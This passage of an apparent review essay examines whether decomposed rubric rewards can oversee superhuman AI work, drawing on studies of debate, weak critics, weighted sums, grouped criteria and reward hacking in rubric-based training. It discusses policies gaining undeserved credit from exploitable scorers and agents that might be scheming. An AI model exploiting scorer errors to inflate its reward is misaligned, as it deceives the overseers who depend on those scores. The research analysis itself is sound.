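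Leakage is less of a worry for Go and colleagues' method because they fitted only the weights and never trained the scorer to predict people's choices. A developer who trained the scorers and the weights together would risk leakage. Yes-or-no scores, such as those in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, leave less room for hidden information than scores from 0 to 100.

Researchers can test whether a scorer's name matches its behaviour. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* for a preference model made of several small scorers, which they call experts. A router sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. The whole model learns from ordinary comparisons, and the experts get their names afterwards, when a language model describes what the 20 prompts on which each expert had the most weight have in common.

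The researchers trained one version normally and another with penalties that encouraged the router to rely on a few experts for each prompt, use all the experts across the data, and keep their scores distinct. To test description fidelity, they had another language model judge whether 200 new examples matched an expert's description, then measured how its verdicts correlated with the router's weights. To test specialisation, they took the 10% of examples where an expert had the most weight and compared that expert's accuracy at predicting people's choices with the average expert's.

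| Version | Description fidelity | Specialisation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.29 | 0.09 points | 84.8% |
| With the added penalties | 0.38 | 15.13 points | 83.8% |

In the ordinary version, the experts' descriptions fitted the router's weights to some extent, but the experts performed almost identically, so their names were a poor guide to how they scored. The penalties fixed much of this but lowered accuracy by one point. Even then, a correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation in the weights unexplained. Among six experts that Wang and colleagues use as examples, the one for requests involving illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities had the highest fidelity, 0.62, but the lowest specialisation, 3.35 points.

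Wang and colleagues also intervened on the router. They used a dataset in which the better answer depends on what the user wants, such as clarity or creativity, and increased the weight of the expert associated with that quality. Giving that expert full weight corrected more than 60% of the choices the model had got wrong without it. Increasing the weight of random experts also changed many choices, so the experts' names account for only part of the effect.

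These experiments make a readable reward more credible, but the experts' names describe kinds of prompt rather than qualities of an answer. Someone who learns that the expert for competition mathematics gave a proof a high score still doesn't know whether it rewarded valid reasoning or a tidy layout. The tests also need examples on which people's choices are a good guide, and a score that tracks safety on those examples might track something else on work people can't check.

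### Smaller claims and isolated scorers

One response is to keep splitting a criterion until each piece is easy to check, as Go and colleagues suggested. The criterion "The plan is well supported" might become forty statements, each of which can be checked against a source. This would turn part of a substantive criterion into reference criteria.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on difficult questions with two possible answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, split the questions and a model's answers into single facts. An automated system searched the web and marked each fact as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and Claude combined the results into a verdict. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

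One failed system doesn't rule out the approach, and newer models might do better. A more general concern is that every statement in an argument can be true and the conclusion still false. Forty accurate citations about nine drugs don't establish that combining the drugs will help a particular patient. Someone still has to judge whether the statements support the conclusion, and in superhuman work that may be the part people can't follow.

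Splitting can also remove context that a judge needs. Zhang and colleagues summarise experiments from 2020 in which William Saunders and others showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A defender could also isolate the scorers from each other, giving each one criterion without the other scores, the weights or any information about which model wrote the plan. The overseers could mix in old cases with known answers so that the scorer couldn't tell which scores would count. These measures are meant to stop a scorer from working out how its score will be used and adjusting it to influence the overall verdict. Isolation should also reduce halo effects, since no scorer sees another's rating.

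Isolation takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it gives limited protection against a capable scorer. If every weight is positive, raising any score raises the reward, so a scorer can help a plan win by rating it highly, even without knowing the formula. The scorer also has to read the plan, and may recognise the author's style or form an overall impression. Go and colleagues used a separate prompt for each criterion, and the scores still mostly rose and fell together. Hiding more of the plan would make it harder for the scorer to judge how the parts interact. Isolation also doesn't prevent unintentional mistakes, which several copies of one model may share.

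### When people cannot check the scorer

A better scorer would make fewer unintentional mistakes, as Go and colleagues' results with larger scorers suggest. But to reliably judge the treatment plan's expected benefit, the scorer must itself be superhuman at that part of medicine. When it gives a score of 0.9, the doctors can't tell whether it judged the plan correctly, made the same mistake as the policy or deliberately misled them.

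The doctors could test the scorer on old treatments with known results. A good record would be real evidence that the scorer can be trusted, although new plans may differ from old ones in ways that matter, and training a policy against the scorer may make its errors worse. But a good record wouldn't justify splitting the verdict into separate criteria, because if the doctors trust the scorer to judge expected benefit, they have almost as much reason to trust its opinion of the whole plan.

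Decomposition is therefore most useful if a weaker judge can reliably score substantive criteria without trusting the stronger model. Several recent experiments have tested ways to do this.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer and defended it, another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge heard only from the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so the researchers could check every verdict. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which combines how well it identifies correct answers with how well it identifies incorrect ones.

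| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

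The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In the pairs that benefited, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This pattern is useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for flawed work. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

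Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges checked much less once a critic joined in. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs and the most capable models were among the successes.

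The successes suggest that debate could help with substantive criteria by letting a critic turn a hard question into an easier one. A judge who can't tell whether a program is correct may still be able to check a critic's claim that it gives the wrong output for a particular input. Similarly, a critic of the treatment plan could point out a known interaction between two drugs. But if the plan's flaw is an effthat medicine hasn't discovered, the critic may have nothing to show the doctors. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to tasks that a program can't check.

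*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests another approach, which requires less of the weak model. The weak model comments on the strong model's answer instead of judging it, and the strong model then revises its work. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a strong model's score rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, a gain of two problems, after it received comments from a model that scored only 40.00%.

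Some of the benefit in these experiments probably comes from giving the strong model a second try. On a test of following instructions, at least one of 16 attempts succeeded 77.8% of the time without revision and 90.8% with ordinary comments. The figure was still 88.0% with bad comments, which were chosen, where possible, because they had spoiled a correct answer. On difficult science questions, the success rate was 83.8% without revision and 90.4% with ordinary comments, but only 83.3% with bad ones.

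Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on the effects of weak comments. Average accuracy on held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The method reduces what the critic has to know, but it still needs a way to check the result. Jin and colleagues kept a comment for training only if the revised answer was correct, so somebody had to know the correct answers.

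*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers experts who can each judge only their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the matching specialist whether it is right. Most replies only rule out an option, but the researchers can still use them to estimate how accurate a model is.

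Suppose there are K options and a model is right with probability A. A right answer never matches the option that the specialist ruled out. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If s is the share of the model's answers that avoid the ruled-out option, then

A = (K − 1)s − (K − 2)

With four options and s = 0.9, the model's accuracy is 0.7. Each reply carries less information than a full answer, so with K options and accuracy A, the estimate needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many replies as ordinary labels to be equally precise. That is about 4 times as many in this example, and 71 times with 16 options and an accuracy of 0.2.

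On medical exam questions, estimates of a model's accuracy from 300 such replies averaged 92.67%, against 92.66% on the full answer key. The close match is partly luck, since the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.67 points. On company reports from 16 industries, replies of this kind gave an estimate of 10.75% with a standard deviation of 16.46 points, which makes the estimate almost useless. Yin and colleagues also successfully used the estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of combining calls to a language model.

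The study used specialists' replies generated from answer keys, so it doesn't show how often real specialists would be wrong or unsure. The method also estimates only average accuracy, not whether a particular answer is right. The main lesson for the treatment plan is that a cardiologist and a kidney specialist could each rule out certain harms without understanding the whole plan. But even if neither finds a problem, that doesn't show the plan will help.

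### Assistance for human judges

The judges in these experiments were models, or answer keys standing in for experts, but Recchia and colleagues tested people. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could chat with GPT-3.5, which was right on three of the four questions when asked directly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers, which didn't improve overall accuracy but did seem to help when the model was wrong.

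The second study gave people more time and let them check answers online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes on research. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of smaller questions from GPT-4 that split up the evaluation. For a Lojban translation, the list included looking up the exact meaning of "klaku" and checking the grammar of a particular phrase.

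The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, against 74% for those who saw only GPT-4's answer. A separate group of ten people with no AI help also scored 73%, and two of the ten did better than all 106 in the main study. Experts thought only about 40% of the smaller questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have helped. But a reviewer who can't answer the main question may also be unable to tell which smaller ones matter.

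Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, even among those who received $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people may have found support for one of the answer's claims and become more confident in its conclusion. An overseer who reads a rubric could make the same mistake if a plan's accurate doses and citations make its expected benefit seem more believable.

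Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They may have succeeded largely by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. That strategy would stop helping once the assistant knew everything they did.

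In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes with ability by having weaker models try to oversee stronger ones in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a wargame. They measured skill with Elo ratings, as in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues, overseers succeeded most often in debate for a given gap in skill, but their success rate fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

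The results of the debate games themselves were more hopeful. Judges did not win less often when the debaters were stronger, and stronger judges won more often. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. But people who oversee superhuman models will face increasingly hard questions while their own abilities stay much the same.

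## Do separate scores add up to a sound overall judgement?

Even if every criterion had a reliable scorer, including the treatment plan's expected benefit, someone would still have to combine the five scores into one reward. Premise 4 is that this reward will be a sound overall judgement.

### Where the weights come from

In the original design, Go and colleagues fitted the fourteen weights to people's choices between whole answers. According to premise 1, people cannot make such choices reliably when the work is superhuman, so the weights would then depend on the same unreliable judgements the design was meant to avoid.

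Fitting the weights to people's choices can undo good scoring. Suppose a scorer detects dangerous drug interactions perfectly, but the doctors who compare whole plans can't see them. The doctors' choices will be unrelated to the interaction score, so the regression will give it a weight close to zero. Go and colleagues also used a penalty that favours the criteria most useful for predicting people's choices. The interaction score would therefore barely affect the overall judgement, even though an overseer needs it because people overlook interactions.

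Developers could instead fit the weights on easier tasks, where people can judge the work or already know the results. This assumes that the criteria matter in the same proportions on harder tasks. For example, doctors might fit weights on treatment plans with two drugs, then use them to score plans with nine. Two drugs form only one pair that could interact, while nine form 36, so interactions would probably decide few of the easy cases and get too little weight in the hard ones.

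Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem in training AI agents to do research that people can't judge. If nobody can evaluate performance on the real task, researchers can't directly measure how well training on an easier task carries over to it. They need either a theory that predicts the carry-over or a better way to evaluate the real task. A decomposed reward was supposed to provide that better evaluation, so it can't depend on researchers already having it.

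People can also set the weights by hand, as Gunjal and colleagues did with their four labels. This avoids having to judge whole plans, but whoever sets the weights has to know how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. With equal weights on the five criteria, a plan that scores a tenth of a point lower on safe doses can make up for it by scoring a tenth of a point higher on expected benefit. Fixed weights apply the same trade-off to every patient, but a doctor might accept it for a dying patient and refuse it for a child with a mild infection.

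Equal weights don't give every criterion equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference in average score between answers that truly meet it and answers that don't. Suppose the scorer averages 0.9 for answers that meet one criterion and 0.1 for those that don't, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another. The gains are 0.8 and 0.2, so meeting the first criterion adds four times as much to the reward on average, even though the weights are equal.

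On a dataset with known answers for each criterion, the measured gains for Mistral-7B, a small language model, averaged about 22 on the model's raw scale, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the average therefore has roughly two and a half times the influence of one whose gain is one standard deviation below it.

When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to make all the gains equal, the share of answer sets that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the correct answers, which an overseer wouldn't have. This was partly because stretching a small gain also stretches the noise in that criterion's scores. Limiting extreme differences between scores worked better. In these experiments, an answer counts as better if it meets more criteria, so they test whether a sum can recover that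 count, not whether the count measures quality.

Fan and colleagues also mention deriving weights from correlations among the criteria and from adjustments during training. Correlations can show which criteria overlap, but not which ones matter.

The exact weights may matter fairly little. Dawes predicted well with equal weights, and Gunjal and colleagues saw no loss in performance when they removed their importance labels. Adding the scores together at all may do more harm than getting the weights slightly wrong.

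### Trading one criterion for another

Suppose someone with crushing chest pain asks a model for advice. The rubric has one critical criterion, telling the person to call an ambulance, with a weight of 3. Four easier criteria have a weight of 1 each: telling the person not to drive, listing common causes, naming the tests that doctors will run, and suggesting questions to ask the doctors.

The weights total 7. An answer that meets all four easy criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 4/7. An answer that says to call an ambulance and lists common causes scores 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. Both answers get the same reward, though the person might die if they rely on the first.

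A weighted sum allows compensation, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. People often want this. The Denver policymakers, for example, had to balance stopping power against the risk of injury, and a weighted sum is a sensible way to do that. But compensation doesn't suit every case, because listing common causes, however thoroughly, doesn't make up for failing to call an ambulance.

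A larger weight helps only partly. With a weight of 5 for the ambulance, the dangerous answer scores 4/9 and the other scores 6/9. Any weight above 4 would put every answer that mentions the ambulance ahead of every answer that doesn't. But training compares several answers to the same prompt, and if the policy has not yet learned to mention the ambulance, none of them will mention it. Training will then favour whichever answer meets the most easy criteria.

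*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains why a policy in training would make such trades. Let pi be the probability that the policy meets criterion i, and wi that criterion's weight. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

Σ wi pi / Σ wi

With equal weights, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 has the same effect on the reward. Recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, but it can already remind someone to drink water. Giving that reminder more often therefore brings the same reward for much less learning. This creates an incentive to improve the reminders instead of emergency recognition, but it doesn't prove that training will do so.

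The researchers tested the incentive before doing any training. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Rewording an answer added about 1 point, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test are no larger than the noise. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping its main advice and mentioning one more medical term.

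### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed remedy borrows from medical protocols, in which missing one step can make the others worthless. A language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If qi is 1 when the answer complies with criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

R = Σ Wk Sk / Σ Wk

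Here Sk is the product of the qi in group k, so it is zero if any qi is zero, and Wk is the group's total weight. A criterion now adds to the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the policy meets all the other criteria in its group. Suppose a group has three criteria with independent scores. Learning the third adds 0.81 of the group's weight to the expected reward if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.04 if it meets each of them 20% of the time.

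The language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. One rubric, for a case of neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, had 32 criteria. The model sorted them into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer gets no credit for the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

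In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and scored its answers in two ways. The rubric score used criteria of the kind the model had trained on. The physician score used criteria that clinicians had written and the researchers had kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores. Each result for a trained model is an average of three runs.

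| Reward used in training | Physician score | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical weights tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

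Training on the weighted sum raised the rubric score by 5.5 points and cut the physician score by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", this model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The model trained on rewritten groups wrote 5,277 characters and met both.

Several other explanations fit the results less well. Answers that were 42% shorter did no better on the physician score, and tripling the critical weights didn't raise it either. Teaching the model to imitate good answers from the rubric dataset raised the physician score to 66.3, so the data don't seem to be the problem. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered nearly a third of the loss, and the rewritten groups recovered 38%.

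The remedy is incomplete, since all the trained versions in the table stayed well below the starting model on the physician score. One reason is that the group scores are still added together. In the car accident example, an answer that failed the emergency group could still earn (118 + 36 + 20) / 233, or about 75% of the reward. The researchers acknowledge that grouping leaves fewer things that can compensate for each other but does not end compensation. A strong penalty on drift from the starting model brought the physician score back to 53.6 with the rewritten groups and 49.3 with the weighted sum, but largely by preventing the model from learning. Both rubric scores were only 28.4 with this penalty.

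The scores also depend on an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a separate check, it agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure). Two other AI judges also rated the model trained on the weighted sum below the starting model, although the judge from the same family as the training scorer found a much smaller drop.

The harm from compensation varies by subject. The researchers compared subjects on four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first. Training on the weighted sum lowered scores on these criteria by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers can't yet explain the increase. Premise 4 may therefore hold well enough for some kinds of work.

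The most awkward result for oversight is that one overall rating based on the whole original list, as in Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, did about as well as the rewritten groups. Giving partial credit for each group also made little difference, so the strict rule may not be what helps. The successful versions all avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding the results. The instructions for writing the groups call for ones that a scorer can judge only by understanding the whole answer. This brings back some of the holistic judgement that the criteria were meant to replace.

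Judges that assess answers as a whole don't necessarily agree, either. Two language models compared pairs of science answers without a rubric. Each pair had one answer from the starting model and one from the model trained on the weighted sum. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model 1% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 90% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges disagreed about whether the extra material was worth the length.

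### What all-or-nothing rules cost

Strict rules can also rank answers badly. Suppose someone groups the chest pain criteria sensibly, putting the advice to call an ambulance with the advice not to drive (total weight 4) and the three pieces of information together (total weight 3). An answer that says to call an ambulance and lists common causes completes neither group, so it scores 0. An answer that gives all the information but never mentions an ambulance scores 3/7.

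Another option is a gate, which checks the essential criteria first and adds up the rest only if the answer passes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for questions about images. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, its reward is the usual weighted sum. The table compares the three rules, with the ambulance as the only essential criterion.

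| What the answer includes | Weighted sum | Two groups | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four easy items, no ambulance | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0 |
| Ambulance and advice not to drive | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Ambulance and common causes | 4/7 | 0 | 4/7 |

The gate gives the most sensible results here, but only because it is obvious which criterion is essential. With the treatment plan, the doctors might not know which one is. Yu and colleagues report average gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points over a reward that checks only the final answer. Those gains come from their whole method, which also changes how the criteria are scored, so they don't show how much the gate contributed.

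Another method, from *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), adjusts the scores using a graph of how the criteria depend on one another. In the sodium bicarbonate example, showing the calculation would earn less credit if the formula was wrong. This is finer-grained than a gate, but the dependencies in the graph have to be correct.

Strict rules also magnify scoring mistakes. Suppose a scorer checks 32 criteria separately and judges each one correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect answer will pass all 32 checks only 38% of the time. If the criteria are grouped in eights, it will pass each group 78% of the time. Under a weighted sum, the same mistakes would lower the answer's score by about 3% on average.

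They can also leave a policy with little to learn from. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into one group, and in about two thirds of the sets of answers compared during training, every answer then received the same reward, so training couldn't favour one over another. The physician score held up at 36.9, but the rubric score fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

Grouping is also poorly suited to tasks that call for breadth. On a test of research questions that rewards covering many topics, the grouped version scored 61.1 and the weighted sum 62.9. The grouped version tended to summarise the main methods and leave out rare ones. That omission would be a serious fault in a literature review, though it might be helpful in advice to a frightened parent.

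### Good parts and a bad whole

Meeting another criterion can make an answer worse, but every rule so far assumes it never does. Suppose drugs A and B each help a patient but are fatal together. A weighted sum that rewards each drug separately must give its highest reward to the plan with both, and the strict rule would require both. The only solution is to score something else, such as whether the drugs are safe together.

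With Dawes's ellipses, a larger value on one feature never turned another into a drawback. Adding up scores is much less trustworthy when a good feature can become harmful in combination with others.

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, consider a related problem in work that a model assembles from parts. They propose training a superhuman model to divide a task into pieces that a human-level AI can solve and judge. The superhuman model then puts the solved pieces together, and a program checks whether the finished solution is correct. The reward combines the result of this check with the human-level AI's ratings of the pieces, but nobody rates whether the finished solution respects human values.

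The proposal therefore assumes that a model which learns to produce acceptable parts will also combine them acceptably. Mai and colleagues call this part-to-complete generalisation, and suggest that the model may grasp the intention behind the ratings and apply it to the whole.

Their example is an agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The task has three parts, each acceptable on its own: asking a guest for their preferred restaurants, finding a restaurant that suits everyone, and booking a table. A sensible program asks every guest, finds a restaurant they all like and books it. A bad program books every restaurant that each guest likes and only then looks for one that suits everyone. With six guests who each name four different places, it would make 24 bookings. Only the order of the steps is wrong, so an overseer who inspected each part separately would find no fault.

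Mai and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to restrict how the model can combine parts. The bad program loops through the guests and, inside that loop, through each guest's restaurants, so a ban on nested loops would block it. But the model could still make the same 24 bookings within the rule by collecting all the names in one loop and booking all the restaurants in a second.

Another remedy is to keep the parts fairly complicated, close to the limit of what a human-level judge can understand. Very simple parts are easy to check, but they leave more of the difficulty in combining them, which nobody checks. Splitting criteria ever more finely may therefore not make them reliable.

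The remaining remedy is to have a human-level AI judge a summary of the complete solution. A summary of the restaurant program would probably reveal the problem if it mentioned the number of bookings. But the overseer then depends on whoever writes the summary to include the details that matter, and is again judging the whole solution, though in a shorter form.

Mai and colleagues report no experiments and call for tests of how far the hypothesis holds. They suggest sandwiching, in which non-experts judge the parts and experts are available to assess the whole. They also argue that checking every part would make loopholes harder to exploit, but in their example every part passes and the loophole remains.

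Decomposed rewards have an advantage here because a scorer sees the finished result, so a property of the whole, such as "makes only one booking", can be a criterion. This works only if people think to list the property and a scorer can judge it. Otherwise, the reward leaves it out.

Fact-checking has a similar difficulty. A text can mislead even if every statement in it is true, because readers infer more than it says. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports finding no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim into small statements preserves its truth. Experiments on splitting claims have had mixed results. Arithmetic is easier because known rules determine how the parts combine. A system called VeriFin checked financial claims against company filings and accepted none of 600 false ones, while competing methods accepted between 6 and 92.

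### Disputed parts and shared errors

Few such rules exist for combining evidence about whether an advanced AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider this problem in a scenario where AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. People would combine the findings into an estimate of the risk. Their paper doesn't discuss rubric rewards, but its objections apply to any method that builds an overall verdict from separate ones.

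One objection is that splitting a hard question can leave parts that experts still dispute. For example, an overseer might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a much more capable agent, and reading the experiment more carefully won't settle that. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each smaller question. Misjudging the relevance of one experiment could invalidate every assessment that relies on it.

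They still think splitting helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often this is true of safety research. The treatment plan only partly meets this condition, since its doses are easy to check but its expected benefit is not.

Their other objection applies even when every part is sound. Suppose ten research papers each report evidence that an agent isn't scheming. Before reading them, an overseer thinks the chance of scheming is 50%. Each result is twice as likely if the agent is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of honesty become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and their results are either all valid or all invalid, they may provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds are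 then 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33%. The uncertainty stated in each paper may be correct, but the overseer would be wrong to treat the papers as independent.

The papers could share errors because the agents that wrote them have the same training, the reviewers have the same biases, or the field relies on the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent, which makes this dependence hard to find.

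The same thing can happen with five scores from one language model. In the earlier example, the new treatment plan scored 0.92 and the standard plan 0.86. Suppose the standard plan's score is exact and each of the new plan's five scores has a typical error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, they partly cancel in the average, leaving a typical error of about 0.045. The chance that the new plan is actually worse is then about 9%. If one mistaken impression affects all five scores equally, the errors don't cancel, and the chance is about 27%. The weighted sum is 0.92 in both cases, so a doctor who sees only the reward can't tell whether the errors are independent or shared.

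If the scorer overrated both plans by the same amount, the error would not affect their ranking. But an error that favours one kind of plan, such as a bias towards confident writing or unfamiliar treatments, could put the worse plan first. A superhuman plan is likely to differ from the standard one in these ways.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a map could show that two papers use the same technique, but would not reveal a shared assumption that nobody had noticed. Using fewer pieces of evidence would make them easier to combine. But if an agent chose which papers to keep, people would have to trust its judgement about which ones mattered most.

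## What happens when a model is trained hard against the criteria

A scorer's errors do more damage when a policy is trained on its scores, because answers that benefit from an error become more common. Premise 5 is that the criteria, the scores and the total stay trustworthy during this training.

### Thirteen parameters and three billion

In a post about their compositional preference model, Go and colleagues gave a simple reason for optimism: "It is really hard to reward-hack with only 13 parameters at hand!" These parameters are the weights on the criteria, and they are too few to store accidental patterns in the data, such as a phrase that the preferred answers in one sample happened to contain. A conventional preference model with 3 billion parameters can learn such a phrase, and a policy that found it would then earn reward for using it without improving its answers.

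That is a good argument about the part of the reward that combines the scores. But a large language model still produces the scores. Write r(y) for the scores an answer deserves and e(y) for the scorer's errors. The reward is then

λ · (r(y) + e(y)) = λ · r(y) + λ · e(y)

Having few weights limits what can go wrong with λ, but it doesn't limit e(y), which can depend on anything in the text that affects the scorer. Suppose a confident opening sentence makes GPT-3.5 overrate an answer by one standard deviation on each of helpfulness, detail and factuality. With the weights that Go and colleagues fitted, this adds 0.246 + 0.235 + 0.187 = 0.668 to the reward, so an answer that deserved to tie with its rival would have a predicted 66% chance of winning. The policy has plenty of parameters with which to learn to write such sentences.

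The paper makes a narrower claim than the post. Go and colleagues write that the model is robust to noise in the sample of comparisons because it has few fitted coefficients, and their experiments support this. Their overoptimisation test only involved choosing among finished answers. Choosing can exploit a scoring error only if one of the sampled answers already benefits from it, whereas reinforcement learning can turn a rare answer that benefits from the error into the policy's usual one.

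Wrong answers that earn high rewards need not look strange. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judges were language models with no special training in judging. They were easy to exploit with ordinary wrong solutions, so an overseer who could not do the math would have noticed nothing odd.

### Measuring undeserved credit

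The most detailed test of premise 5 comes from the data company Scale AI. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a rubric reward can fail. The scorer may give an answer credit for criteria it doesn't meet, or the scorer may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric may still give worse answers higher scores.

Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it for five passes over either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong scorer, GPT-OSS-120B. All four runs used the same training settings.

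A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the answers, using the same rubrics and instructions. The panel played no part in training. Before training, the researchers compared the two scorers with the panel's majority verdict on the starting model's answers.

| Scorer | Agreement with panel, medicine | Agreement, science | Undeserved credit, medicine | Undeserved credit, science |
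|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The last two columns show the share of all verdicts in which the scorer gave credit and the panel did not. Someone choosing a scorer might reasonably accept a rate of 10% from a cheap model.

A rising reward during training can reflect better answers, more undeserved credit or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. Every 25 training steps, they had it answer the same 300 test prompts and calculated an exploitation rate:

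exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training scorer accepts it now but did not accept it 25 steps earlier. Here is an invented case with four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel models that reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
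| Says to stop the drug and explains why | 4 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Lists three warning signs | 3 | No | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends a blood test | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |

The new credits have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects credits worth 4, so the rate is 40%. The criterion on the likely cause doesn't count because its undeserved credit isn't new. The criterion on warning signs doesn't count as an error because one panel model accepts the credit. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, the rate would be 70%. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

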